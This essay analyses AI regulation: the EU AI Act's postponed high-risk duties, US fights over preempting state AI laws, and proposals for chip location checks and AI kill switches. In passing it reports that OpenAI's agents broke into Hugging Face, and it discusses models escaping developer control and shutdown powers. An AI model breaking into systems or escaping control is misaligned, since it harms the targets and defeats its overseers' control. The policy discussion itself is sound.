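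The €400,000 figure for a small business appears to combine CEPS's highest estimate for setting up a quality management system, €330,000, with a year's maintenance at €71,400. A company that already has such a system would pay much less. If €400,000 is 40 percent of a company's profits, a year's maintenance alone would be about 7 percent of them. That is still a serious expense, and it would justify help with compliance or simpler rules for small firms, some of which the Omnibus provides.

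Five years later, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), head of the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, repeated the 40 percent and 20 percent figures as part of the campaign for postponement. In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, she asked for more time to discuss which systems should count as high-risk. The same article gave DIGITALEUROPE's own estimate of €3.3 billion a year. Over five years that would come to €16.5 billion, about half the amount in the headline.

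She also described a case that is more informative than the totals. Animals kept triggering the safety barriers at a factory and stopping production at night, so the manufacturer developed an AI camera to tell them apart from people. It abandoned the project after assessing what the Act would require. Critics predict this kind of effect, but the story is hard to check because she did not name the company. If the camera was safe, the factory lost a useful device. But a camera that mistakes a person for an animal could leave a dangerous machine running, and the Act requires testing and documentation to prevent such errors.

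Bonefeld-Dahl noted that Europe receives only 7.5 percent of the world's AI investment. The high-risk duties had not yet started, so they cannot have directly caused this low share, although some investors may have been put off because they expected them. Economists have studied a closer precedent, the EU's 2018 data-protection law, by comparing investment before and after it took effect.

### Who waits for protection

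Job applicants, employees, borrowers, students and migrants will wait an extra 16 months for the Act's protection, and patients who depend on AI in medical devices an extra 12. In the meantime, EU laws on discrimination, data protection and product safety still apply. A rejected applicant can already sue for discrimination, but will struggle to prove it if the employer never said that it used AI and the provider kept no records of how the system works.

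In April 2026, 32 organisations, including the European consumer group BEUC and the digital-rights network EDRi, signed an open letter against a related proposal to move the AI duties for products out of the Act and into the separate law for each type of product. They warned of a "structural gap" in protection. Critics of the proposal cited a finding by TÜV AI.Lab, a German testing venture, that 11 of 12 such laws contained no requirements specific to AI. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) replied that the finding described "the status quo" and not the result of the move, since legislators would add AI requirements to those laws. That is a fair answer about the move, but it supports the critics' point about postponement, because a delay prolongs the status quo.

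In the end, legislators moved only the duties for machinery. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

Bonefeld-Dahl argued that there had been "no red flags" in the regulated product sectors. This would be stronger evidence that waiting does little harm if someone had been looking systematically for problems with AI. The Act would improve that evidence by requiring providers of high-risk systems to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents.

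For some people the postponement will last much longer than 16 months. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the Omnibus, a system already on the market when the duties start stays exempt until its provider significantly changes the design, and the provider can keep selling new copies. Suppose a lender puts a credit-scoring system into service in November 2027 and keeps the same design until 2032. On the original timetable the system would have had to comply from its first day. Now its borrowers will go without the Act's protection for more than four years. But systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change, as Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* notes.

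The exemption could have the side effect of leading providers to put off improvements, including ones that would make a system fairer or safer, if redesigning the system would mean losing the exemption.

### A fixed date instead of a trigger

The Commission originally proposed that the duties start 6 months (for Annex III) or 12 months (for Annex I) after it confirmed that standards or other suitable guidance were available. The dates in December 2027 and August 2028 were the latest the duties could start. The Council and the Parliament both rejected this mechanism and made those dates the fixed start dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

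With a fixed date, people therefore get protection no earlier than they would have under the Commission's plan, and possibly later. If the standards had been ready at the end of January 2027, the Commission's trigger would have started the Annex III duties at the end of July, four months before the fixed date. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, the duties will start anyway, with the wasted work that the delay was meant to prevent.

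The Parliament preferred fixed dates because they would make the law clearer and more predictable, a spokesperson told Pinsent Masons. This helps companies, which cannot easily plan around an announcement that might come at any time. The trigger would also have given companies whose employees help to write the standards a reason to work slowly. But predictability does not justify a delay of 16 months in particular, since August 2026 was just as predictable until the Commission proposed to change it.

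In October 2026 the quality management standard was still the only one finished of the standards the Commission had requested for high-risk systems. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the standards on risk management and trustworthiness among those still in development. After a standard is published, the Commission has to check it against the Act and list it in the EU's Official Journal before companies that follow it are presumed to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

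A company that needs 12 months to put a standard into practice would have to receive it by 2 December 2026 to be ready for the Annex III duties. A company that needs six months would have to receive it by 2 June 2027. Many companies will probably miss the earlier date through no fault of their own, and they could then ask for another postponement on the same grounds. The Legal 500 advises companies not to count on one, because the Omnibus fixes the dates whether or not the standards are ready. However, the original Act also set fixed dates, which legislators later postponed.

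## State AI laws in the United States: the case for a moratorium

While the European Union postponed a single law, opponents of state AI laws in the United States have tried to stop fifty legislatures at once, arguing that the laws would together do harm that no single state intends. They propose preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Some of their proposals would replace the state duties with federal ones, but the ten-year moratorium that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 would have set no federal duties in their place.

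The argument for a moratorium has three parts. States may impose incompatible duties on the same company. Even compatible laws may cost so much to follow that only large companies can afford to comply. The combined burden may also slow American developers until Chinese ones overtake them. These harms could occur even if each state weighed its own bill correctly, because no legislature is responsible for the combined effect.

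### From the Senate vote to the executive order

Supporters of the moratorium warned that without it the country would lose an AI arms race to China, as the law professor Gilad Abiri recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Later that year, Republican leaders in the House tried and failed to put preemption of state AI laws into the annual defence bill. Kleinman called the attempt bad for business in *The federal government is becoming an agent of AI chaos*.

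President Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose laws the administration considered "onerous" would also lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reported that Trump presented the order as a way to keep pace with China and that his adviser David Sacks promised to spare laws on children's safety. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, objected that "an executive order can't block states". The order repealed no state laws and could only threaten states with lawsuits and the loss of money.

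The administration also put pressure on individual states. In February 2026 a White House office told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican bill on frontier models. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law implicitly overrides a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

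### Colorado's AI Act

Many observers considered Colorado's act of May 2024 the most aggressive state AI law in the country, according to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement Of Its Landmark AI*. It covered "high-risk" systems, which help decide matters such as who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Developers of these systems and businesses that used them had to protect people from discrimination. The businesses also had to run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact and tell people when AI was involved in an important decision about them.

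Governor Jared Polis signed the act only after publicly asking the legislature to revisit it, as National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026) recounts. The libertarian Cato Institute quotes his fear that it would deter "an industry that is fueling critical technological advancements across our state". Dozens of the state's small businesses and start-ups had raised the same concern. The institute goes too far when it describes the law as prohibiting innovations that had not first been shown to be safe. The act required companies to look for and guard against discrimination, but they did not need the state's approval to use a system.

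The act was due to start on 1 February 2026. Critics wanted time to narrow it, but legislators repeatedly failed to agree on how, and in 2025 they moved the start to June 2026. That autumn Polis convened a working group. The legislature adopted the group's plan largely intact, and on 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which starts on 1 January 2027. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, who sponsored both laws, called the first "pretty aggressive" and said he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

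Colorado's replacement law, SB 26-189, drops the duty of care, the risk management programme and the impact assessments. A business must still disclose that it uses an automated system. If the system contributes to a refusal or a much worse price, the business must explain the decision within 30 days, and the person affected can ask it to correct wrong data and have a human review the result. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $20,000, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). In some cases a company has 60 days to correct a violation before it faces enforcement, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026).

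These rights help an applicant who was rejected because the system had the wrong date of birth. They help less against discrimination, which usually shows up only when someone compares many applicants. Explaining one rejection won't show that the system turns down older people twice as often as younger ones. The impact assessments would have made businesses look for such patterns, so the rewrite reduced the burden partly by giving up some of the act's purpose.

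The new law has no exemption for small businesses, and it removes the protection that the old one gave to companies following recognised risk management standards. The duties are lighter, but they now apply to some of the small firms that the critics wanted to protect.

Nobody can tell whether Polis's forecast was right, because the 2024 duties never applied to anyone. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had sued over the act, but Colorado rewrote it before any court ruled. The postponements led to a political compromise but produced no evidence of how businesses would have responded to the original duties. The legislature would have had some evidence if it had applied those duties to a few large employers from February 2026.

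### Do the laws conflict?

Two state laws conflict in the strict sense only if a company has to break one to obey the other. Many differences between state laws don't create such a conflict. For example, if one state requires an incident report within 15 days and another within three, a company that reports within three days satisfies both.

Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, said at a panel on 1 December 2026 that some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the collection or retention of the personal information needed to do so. That would be closer to a true conflict, but *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), which reports his remarks, names no statutes, so the claim is hard to check. A company could often comply by looking at a document and deleting it at once. It would face a real conflict if one law required it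 to keep proof of the check and another required it to destroy that proof.

State legislators have tended to copy each other on frontier models. Utah's HB 286 had the same $500 million revenue threshold and 15-day deadline for reporting incidents as California's SB 53, to judge by the summary in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A developer that already complied in California would have had some additional work in Utah, including a child protection plan for its most popular chatbots, but the two states' requirements would not have conflicted.

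The number of bills is a poor measure of how much state laws conflict. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, and 131 became law. Many laws with "AI" in the title require nothing of developers. The Cato Institute reported that by May 2024, 28 states had passed legislation to study AI, and 18 had made it a crime to use AI for nonconsensual pornographic deepfakes. Laws that order studies don't conflict with other laws, and an honest developer can easily obey several laws against the same crime.

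The more important distinction is between laws on how people use AI and laws on how developers build it. An employer can send Colorado's notice to applicants in Colorado and leave its practice elsewhere unchanged. A developer cannot sensibly train a separate model for each state, so one state's rules on training affect users everywhere. The Cato Institute calls this the "Sacramento Effect", after California's capital. This effect is a good reason for a single national rule on development. But if every developer follows California's rule, the country already has one standard in practice. The objection is then that Californians chose the standard for everyone else, not that developers face a patchwork of state laws.

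### Compliance costs

Schruers also argued that inconsistent rules burden small companies most. The reasoning is sound, because much of the cost of following a law does not depend on a company's size. Suppose keeping up with each state's AI law costs $40,000 a year and twenty states have one. The total of $800,000 is 0.16 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year and 16 percent for one that takes in $5 million. Legislators can prevent this by exempting small companies, as California largely did for frontier models, but Colorado's new law shows that they do not always do so.

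The industry's best-known figure is an estimate of federal savings, not of this cost. In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. More than 90% of the estimate therefore depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises output. A legislator who doubts that state laws do much harm has no reason to accept those assumptions.

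Schruers said that some services might withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult. Keith reports this as a forecast and gives no example of a service that has left. In May 2026 CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, a broad AI law, because it risked "creating a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. Once the law's duties apply, researchers could test the forecast by comparing the AI products on sale in Connecticut with those in neighbouring states.

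Major technology companies are among those lobbying Congress for preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). They would have less reason to want differing state laws gone if those laws mainly protected them from smaller competitors. This is only weak evidence against such protection, because the laws could cost large companies money and still cost small ones much more relative to their size.

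### The race with China

Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana combined the two best-known arguments when she backed a federal bill in June 2026. She said America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Vice President J.D. Vance had warned at a summit in Paris the year before that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry".

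Abiri calls this way of thinking the "Regulation Sacrifice", because it gives up oversight for speed. He rejects the three assumptions he says it needs: that a lead won through speed lasts, that regulation seriously slows developers, and that a country is safer if it gets ahead without safeguards.

He argues that a lead would not last, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. This does suggest that a lead of a few months soon disappears. But people who fear China can conclude that, with so small a gap, any slowdown could end the American lead.

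For the second assumption, Abiri relies largely on research into environmental regulation, which has generally found small effects on competitiveness. This research is only a rough guide to AI, because a model can be out of date within a year. Small effects also can't support his much stronger claim that environmental standards "created" Tesla and BYD. Still, those who say that a particular law slows developers a lot bear the burden of proof. A law that took up 1 percent of a laboratory's effort would delay a year's work by less than four days.

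Abiri's best reply is to the third assumption. Safeguards such as screening orders for synthetic DNA protect Americans from weapons that AI could help an adversary build, so a country that drops them to move faster may end up less secure. This argument supports safeguards against catastrophic misuse but not Colorado's notices to job applicants, which have to be justified by their effect on those applicants.

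The race argument is dangerous mainly because people can use it against nearly every safeguard without asking how much time the safeguard takes or what it prevents. Nearly all safeguards take some time, including the security that keeps Chinese spies from stealing a model.

The administration itself did not put the US lead over China above every other goal. In December 2025, the same month as the order against state laws, it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. These approvals do not refute the race argument, but it is hard to see how a state's disclosure rule could help Chinese developers as much as that many chips would.

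### Mistakes that harden

The case for waiting is stronger when it does not rely on the argument about China. Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that legislators who act quickly get details wrong, and that statutes are "sticky" because companies adapt to them and some come to depend on them. A large state's mistakes can also spread to other states. California's furniture flammability rule effectively became a national standard, and manufacturers met it with flame retardants that may be toxic. The harm to health became clear only later. This example gives the argument a precedent and a clear mechanism, which many forecasts of side effects lack.

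They add that states may demand audits without hiring anyone who can judge them, which would add paperwork without improving safety. National Law Review's *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* (2025), which supports a moratorium, makes a similar point about expertise. It cites a study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, which found that innovation in medical implants fell sharply when the companies supplying polymers for them faced a sudden rise in the risk of lawsuits. That finding is a reason for caution about supplier liability, whether a state or Congress imposes it. The article also claims that nobody knows the full range of side effects early regulation might have, but it identifies no mechanism, and the same claim could count equally against a moratorium.

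The stickiness of laws matters more the longer a mistake takes to repair. Colorado replaced its act two years after passing it, and California rewrote its companion chatbot law within a year. Both are favourable cases, because companies had not had long to build their businesses around either law. In the earlier example, a law prevents 10 units of harm a year and its side effect, if it occurs, causes 40. If repair takes two years, the side effect causes 80 units of harm in total. A ten-year moratorium gives up 100 units of protection, so it is worse than passing the law even if the side effect is certain. If repair takes ten years, the side effect causes 400 units, and the moratorium is better once the probability of the side effect exceeds 25 percent, provided that waiting is sure to reveal the problem. Under the same condition, a three-year moratorium is better above 37.5 percent if repair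 takes two years, and above 7.5 percent if it takes ten.

Dickinson and Frazier mostly recommend alternatives to a moratorium. They say that if legislators must act, they should write laws that expire unless evidence justifies renewal, take effect only when an agency can enforce them, and require a later review of their effects. Until then, Dickinson and Frazier would rely on courts to apply existing rules on negligence and defective products. Those rules adapt to new facts, but courts usually apply them after someone has suffered harm, and no company could pay for a large enough disaster. Dickinson and Frazier also want any federal law to be narrow, evidence-backed and temporary, and a ten-year ban on state laws would have met none of these criteria.

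### The side effects of a moratorium

A moratorium has consequences too, and the most serious is that it stops legislators from learning. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator who wrote HB 286, calls states "laboratories of democracy" that can test different approaches for Congress. After ten years without state rules, Congress would know little more about how American companies respond to them than it did at the start. In the formula, a moratorium lowers q, the chance that waiting reveals the problem, and the case for delay depends most on q.

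A moratorium also leaves nobody to act when Congress does not. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that opposes preemption, said in June 2026 that state lawmakers had been the "backstop for tech accountability" for two decades while Congress stalled. By December, Congress had still not passed a general AI law.

A freeze could also block state laws that its sponsors meant to keep. In June 2026, 203 state legislators warned that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court to strike down state measures". This is also an argument from unintended consequences, and a fairly specific one. A bill may block state rules on building AI and permit rules on using it, but many rules affect both. A company that dislikes a chatbot law can argue that the law governs development, and the state then has to defend it for years before the question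 is settled. Congress can reduce the risk with a clause that resolves doubtful cases in the states' favour.

Supporters of preemption want to act more quickly than people who argue for waiting usually do. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, said that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption," because states keep adopting their own laws. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, and it is an equally strong argument against delaying safety rules.

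### Bargaining over a federal law

After the Senate vote, several advocates of preemption offered concessions in exchange for it. Dean Ball's October 2025 proposal, in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, would have barred states from passing several kinds of AI law for three years while frontier developers published how they test for and reduce serious risks. Senator Marsha Blackburn proposed in March 2026 to displace state laws only where they conflict with her bill, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*.

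The main negotiations were between Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In June they released a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In July they introduced the part about frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

| Proposal | State laws displaced | Federal duties in return |
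|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | State regulation of AI, for ten years | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on how developers build models, for three years unless Congress renews the freeze | Safety plans, audits every six months, penalties up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Safety plans, incident reports, independent review |
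| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Testing, safety plans, independent evaluation, power to seek a court order against a model |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the federal one | As in the FRONTIER Act, with wider incident reporting |

In the June draft, the federal safety duties and the freeze on state rules would expire together unless Congress renewed them. Dickinson and Frazier recommend this kind of temporary law, which would prevent the freeze from outlasting the duties that justify it. The freeze would still cover more than catastrophic risk. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, according to Trahan's office, it would displace a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on labelling AI content.

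Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating its own draft bill. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing over $1 billion in damage, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would need an order from a federal judge, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

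In June Anthropic had written that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Critics doubted that its draft was strong enough to meet that condition. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi), Zvi Mowshowitz objected that states would lose important laws in exchange for some transparency and little enforcement. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, especially in the powers to make detailed rules and to shut models down in an emergency. He explained the weakness by noting that a president who disliked a particular company could abuse such powers. That risk is serious, but the requirement for a judge's order already guards against much of it.

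Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that preemption should be narrow, "even scalpel-like", in a statement that thezvi reproduces. He said the draft left states free to protect children and whistleblowers, and favoured state powers where its wording was ambiguous. Anthropic also planned to clarify that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut a model down. Cimino acknowledged that some members of Congress would not vote for a safety law unless it also limited regulation. That is the best argument for accepting some preemption, though its strength depends on who sits in Congress.

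In November the Democrats won both houses, and on the 19th Trahan published an outline that changed the terms to "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by the end of the month, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. A floor removes most of the objections to preemption, but also most of what industry wanted from it, since companies would still have to follow the stricter states' laws. Courts would also have to decide which law is more protective, which is easy when two laws set different deadlines for the same report, but much harder when one requires audits and the other makes developers liable for damage.

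At the panel on 1 December, Alan Butler, the head of EPIC, argued that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. Schruers wanted one standard for all fifty states. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government and children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. He thought even a three-year freeze was too long, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Butler did not expect a law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident of one. Fiefia plans to bring his bill back to the Utah legislature in the coming session.

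## Location checks and shutdown mechanisms for AI chips and models

The chip maker Nvidia argues that if governments require remote controls inside AI chips, attackers could take over those controls. Unlike the harms that critics of state AI laws predict, this one would not depend on how companies react to the requirement.

The force of this warning depends on the measure, and people often confuse three of them:

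- A location check establishes roughly where an exported chip is. An inspector can visit a data centre and count the chips, or a server at a known place can send a chip a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away.
- Remote disabling lets someone other than the owner stop a chip from working. A chip that needs a regularly renewed licence to run also belongs here, because whoever issues the licences can refuse to renew one.
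- Model suspension means that a company can stop its own AI model on the servers it controls, as SB 1047 would have required in California. The chips keep working and can run something else.

### Two bills in Congress

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers send them there through other countries. US prosecutors allege that one intermediary bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and that about $510 million worth reached China within a few weeks, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

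Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to detect such smuggling. The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) defined a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include software, hardware and physical measures. According to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, the bill left open the possibility of remote kill switches.

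In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a milder version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0. It does not require location-tracking technology or remote disabling, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, and periodic audits at the customer's site could be enough, according to the bill text quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package with few changes, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has done every year for half a century.

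The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require some companies to be able to shut down their AI models or cut off particular users. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. After an incident such as a loss of control, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to take either step, with a penalty of up to $20 million a day for disobeying.

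The bill was still in a House committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before it lapses in January.

### Nvidia's argument against built-in switches

In August 2025 David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer, set out the company's objection to built-in kill switches in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He called them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" because they create a single point of failure, and he predicted that they would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". He distinguished them from the feature that remotely wipes a lost phone, which the phone's owner chooses and controls. He compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

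Reber also listed machines that contain Nvidia chips, including medical scanners, air-traffic radar and game consoles. The list makes the danger look wider than it is, because the Chip Security Act concerns advanced AI chips sent abroad, most of which go into data centres. But an attacker who switched off several large data centres at once would still do serious damage.

Hardware flaws can also take much longer to repair than software flaws. In the earlier example, the side effect does four times as much harm a year as the measure prevents, and a year's delay is certain to remove it. If the flaw is in the chip and lasts five years, waiting is better if the probability of the side effect exceeds 5 percent, but waiting is never better if a software update can fix the flaw within a month.

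### The Clipper chip and the wiretap intrusions

Reber's main precedent was the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones that the US government introduced in 1993. Two government agencies each kept half of every chip's key, so investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen in. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, described a flaw that let users keep the encryption while blocking government access. Few people bought Clipper products, and the government gave up the plan within a few years.

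The Clipper episode is good evidence that customers avoid a product if the government holds a key to it, at least when they can buy one without such a key. It is weaker evidence that attackers exploit built-in access, because the flaw Blaze found did not let strangers listen to anyone's calls, and too few people used the chip to make it a valuable target.

Intrusions disclosed in 2024 are much better evidence about attackers. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires American telephone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can tap a line. In October 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had reached the systems companies use for these wiretaps. In November the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency said that hackers had copied information subject to court-ordered requests. The hackers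 also stole ordinary call records, so the interception systems were not the only weak point.

Remote disabling is the mechanism most like a wiretap system, because it would also let someone other than the owner act on the owner's equipment, and anyone who stole the credentials could do the same. A stolen kill switch would stop machines rather than reveal secrets, so owners would notice the attack sooner, but only after the damage was done.

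A location check is much less like a wiretap, because it doesn't read the owner's data or control the chip. An on-site audit adds no remote connection. The main thing to steal would be the records. Rehman notes that the committee's version would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip, and wants this made compulsory. Such a register would help enforcement, but it would also interest spies and saboteurs, so the department would have to protect it well.

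A location check can reveal less than a chip's exact address. To enforce an export rule, the government only needs to know that the chip is outside a forbidden country. In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), Asher Brass and Onni Aarne proposed using timed replies, which show only the chip's maximum distance from the server that contacts it.

It is less clear whether model suspension carries the same risk as the telephone companies' interception systems. The companies ran those systems themselves, so leaving the controls with a private company is not much protection. But they had to build a capability their business did not need, whereas any company running a large online service needs to be able to take it offline for repairs. Lieu's bill therefore adds little new access. It does let the government verify a shutdown through telemetry (data that a company's systems send automatically),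 and a badly designed connection could create a weakness.

### Nvidia's interest and its own tracking software

Nvidia earns the same from a chip whether or not somebody later smuggles it. It also made $2.4 billion from selling less advanced chips to China in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland. It would probably have opposed a mandate even if the security risk were small, so its claim that the risk is large should hardly change anyone's estimate of it. The evidence of the 2024 intrusions doesn't depend on Nvidia's word, because agencies that don't sell chips confirmed them. The weight of that evidence depends on how closely the breached systems resemble the proposed measure. Nvidia's interest matters here only because companies choose precedents that favour them, which is a reason to look for others.

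Nvidia's later conduct is evidence about whether location checks are feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Exame, Reuters had already revealed in December 2025 that Nvidia had software that could estimate which country a chip was in by timing its communication with Nvidia's servers. Customers install the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, themselves. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it is open source and cannot disable a chip.

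Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, said in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him of chip tracking, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster's recollection alone would be modest evidence that tracking is feasible.

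On 30 November, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States must install Fleet Intelligence. The software already covered more than 100,000 processors, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia's chief executive was due to testify in the Senate that week, so political pressure may explain the timing. But pressure can't make an infeasible technology work, and a company is unlikely to impose software it considers dangerous on its customers.

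This evidence undermines the trade association's claim about feasibility, but it does not contradict Reber, whose post supported transparent monitoring software that customers agree to. It also does not show whether the checks reduce smuggling. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) observes that the number of chips covered does not measure how well the system prevents diversion. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start.

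The Chip Security Act's deadlines have become longer. The 2025 version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require a basic security mechanism, and the committee's version gives it a year. If the bill becomes law in December 2026, the requirement could start as late as December 2027. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, assumes industry pressure caused the change but offers no evidence. More advanced mechanisms could take about four years, because the department must first study them and then has up to two more years to require any.

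The longer wait is easier to defend for the advanced mechanisms, because a study could show whether a design is safe before manufacturers build it into chips that are hard to repair. There is less to learn by postponing audits and software checks, since Nvidia is already introducing them and could correct software mistakes with an update.

Companies have some reason to see location checks as a first step towards remote disabling. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require an advanced chip to have a licence to operate, verified before the chip could connect. The wiretap precedent would be a serious objection to that bill, but it is a poor reason to reject the present one, which Congress could amend to bar any required mechanism from stopping or altering a chip.

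### China's accusation and foreign buyers' trust

In the summer of 2025, after the United States lifted its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. According to aggregoctt's *Nvidia warns of disaster*, the regulator claimed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking" and can be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied the claim.

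This partly supports Reber's claim about trust. A foreign government treated a possible shutdown switch as a security problem and did not distinguish location tracking from remote shutdown. Other buyers may also confuse the two, so even a harmless location check could reduce sales.

But China made the accusation before Congress had passed any such requirement, so rejecting the Chip Security Act would not have prevented it. China also wants its own chip makers to replace Nvidia and would lose smuggled chips if the checks worked, so it would probably have complained whether or not it was worried about security. That makes its accusation weak evidence of how buyers in Europe or Southeast Asia would behave. Those buyers can inspect Fleet Intelligence's code, which should reassure them more than a denial would.

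Nvidia's new requirement will test the claim. If foreign neoclouds switch to other suppliers to avoid the software, the fear of lost American sales will look more reasonable. The original bill's sponsors predicted the opposite, that better verification would let the government relax export controls and approve larger shipments to more partner countries.

### Government orders to suspend a model

Critics of the AI Kill Switch Act worry more about the government than about hackers. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who expects officials to misuse the power or create "different problems that we can't anticipate". He described one mechanism, in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to be safer. A detailed safety standard could have that effect, but it is hard to see how requiring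 companies to keep an off switch would make them more careless.

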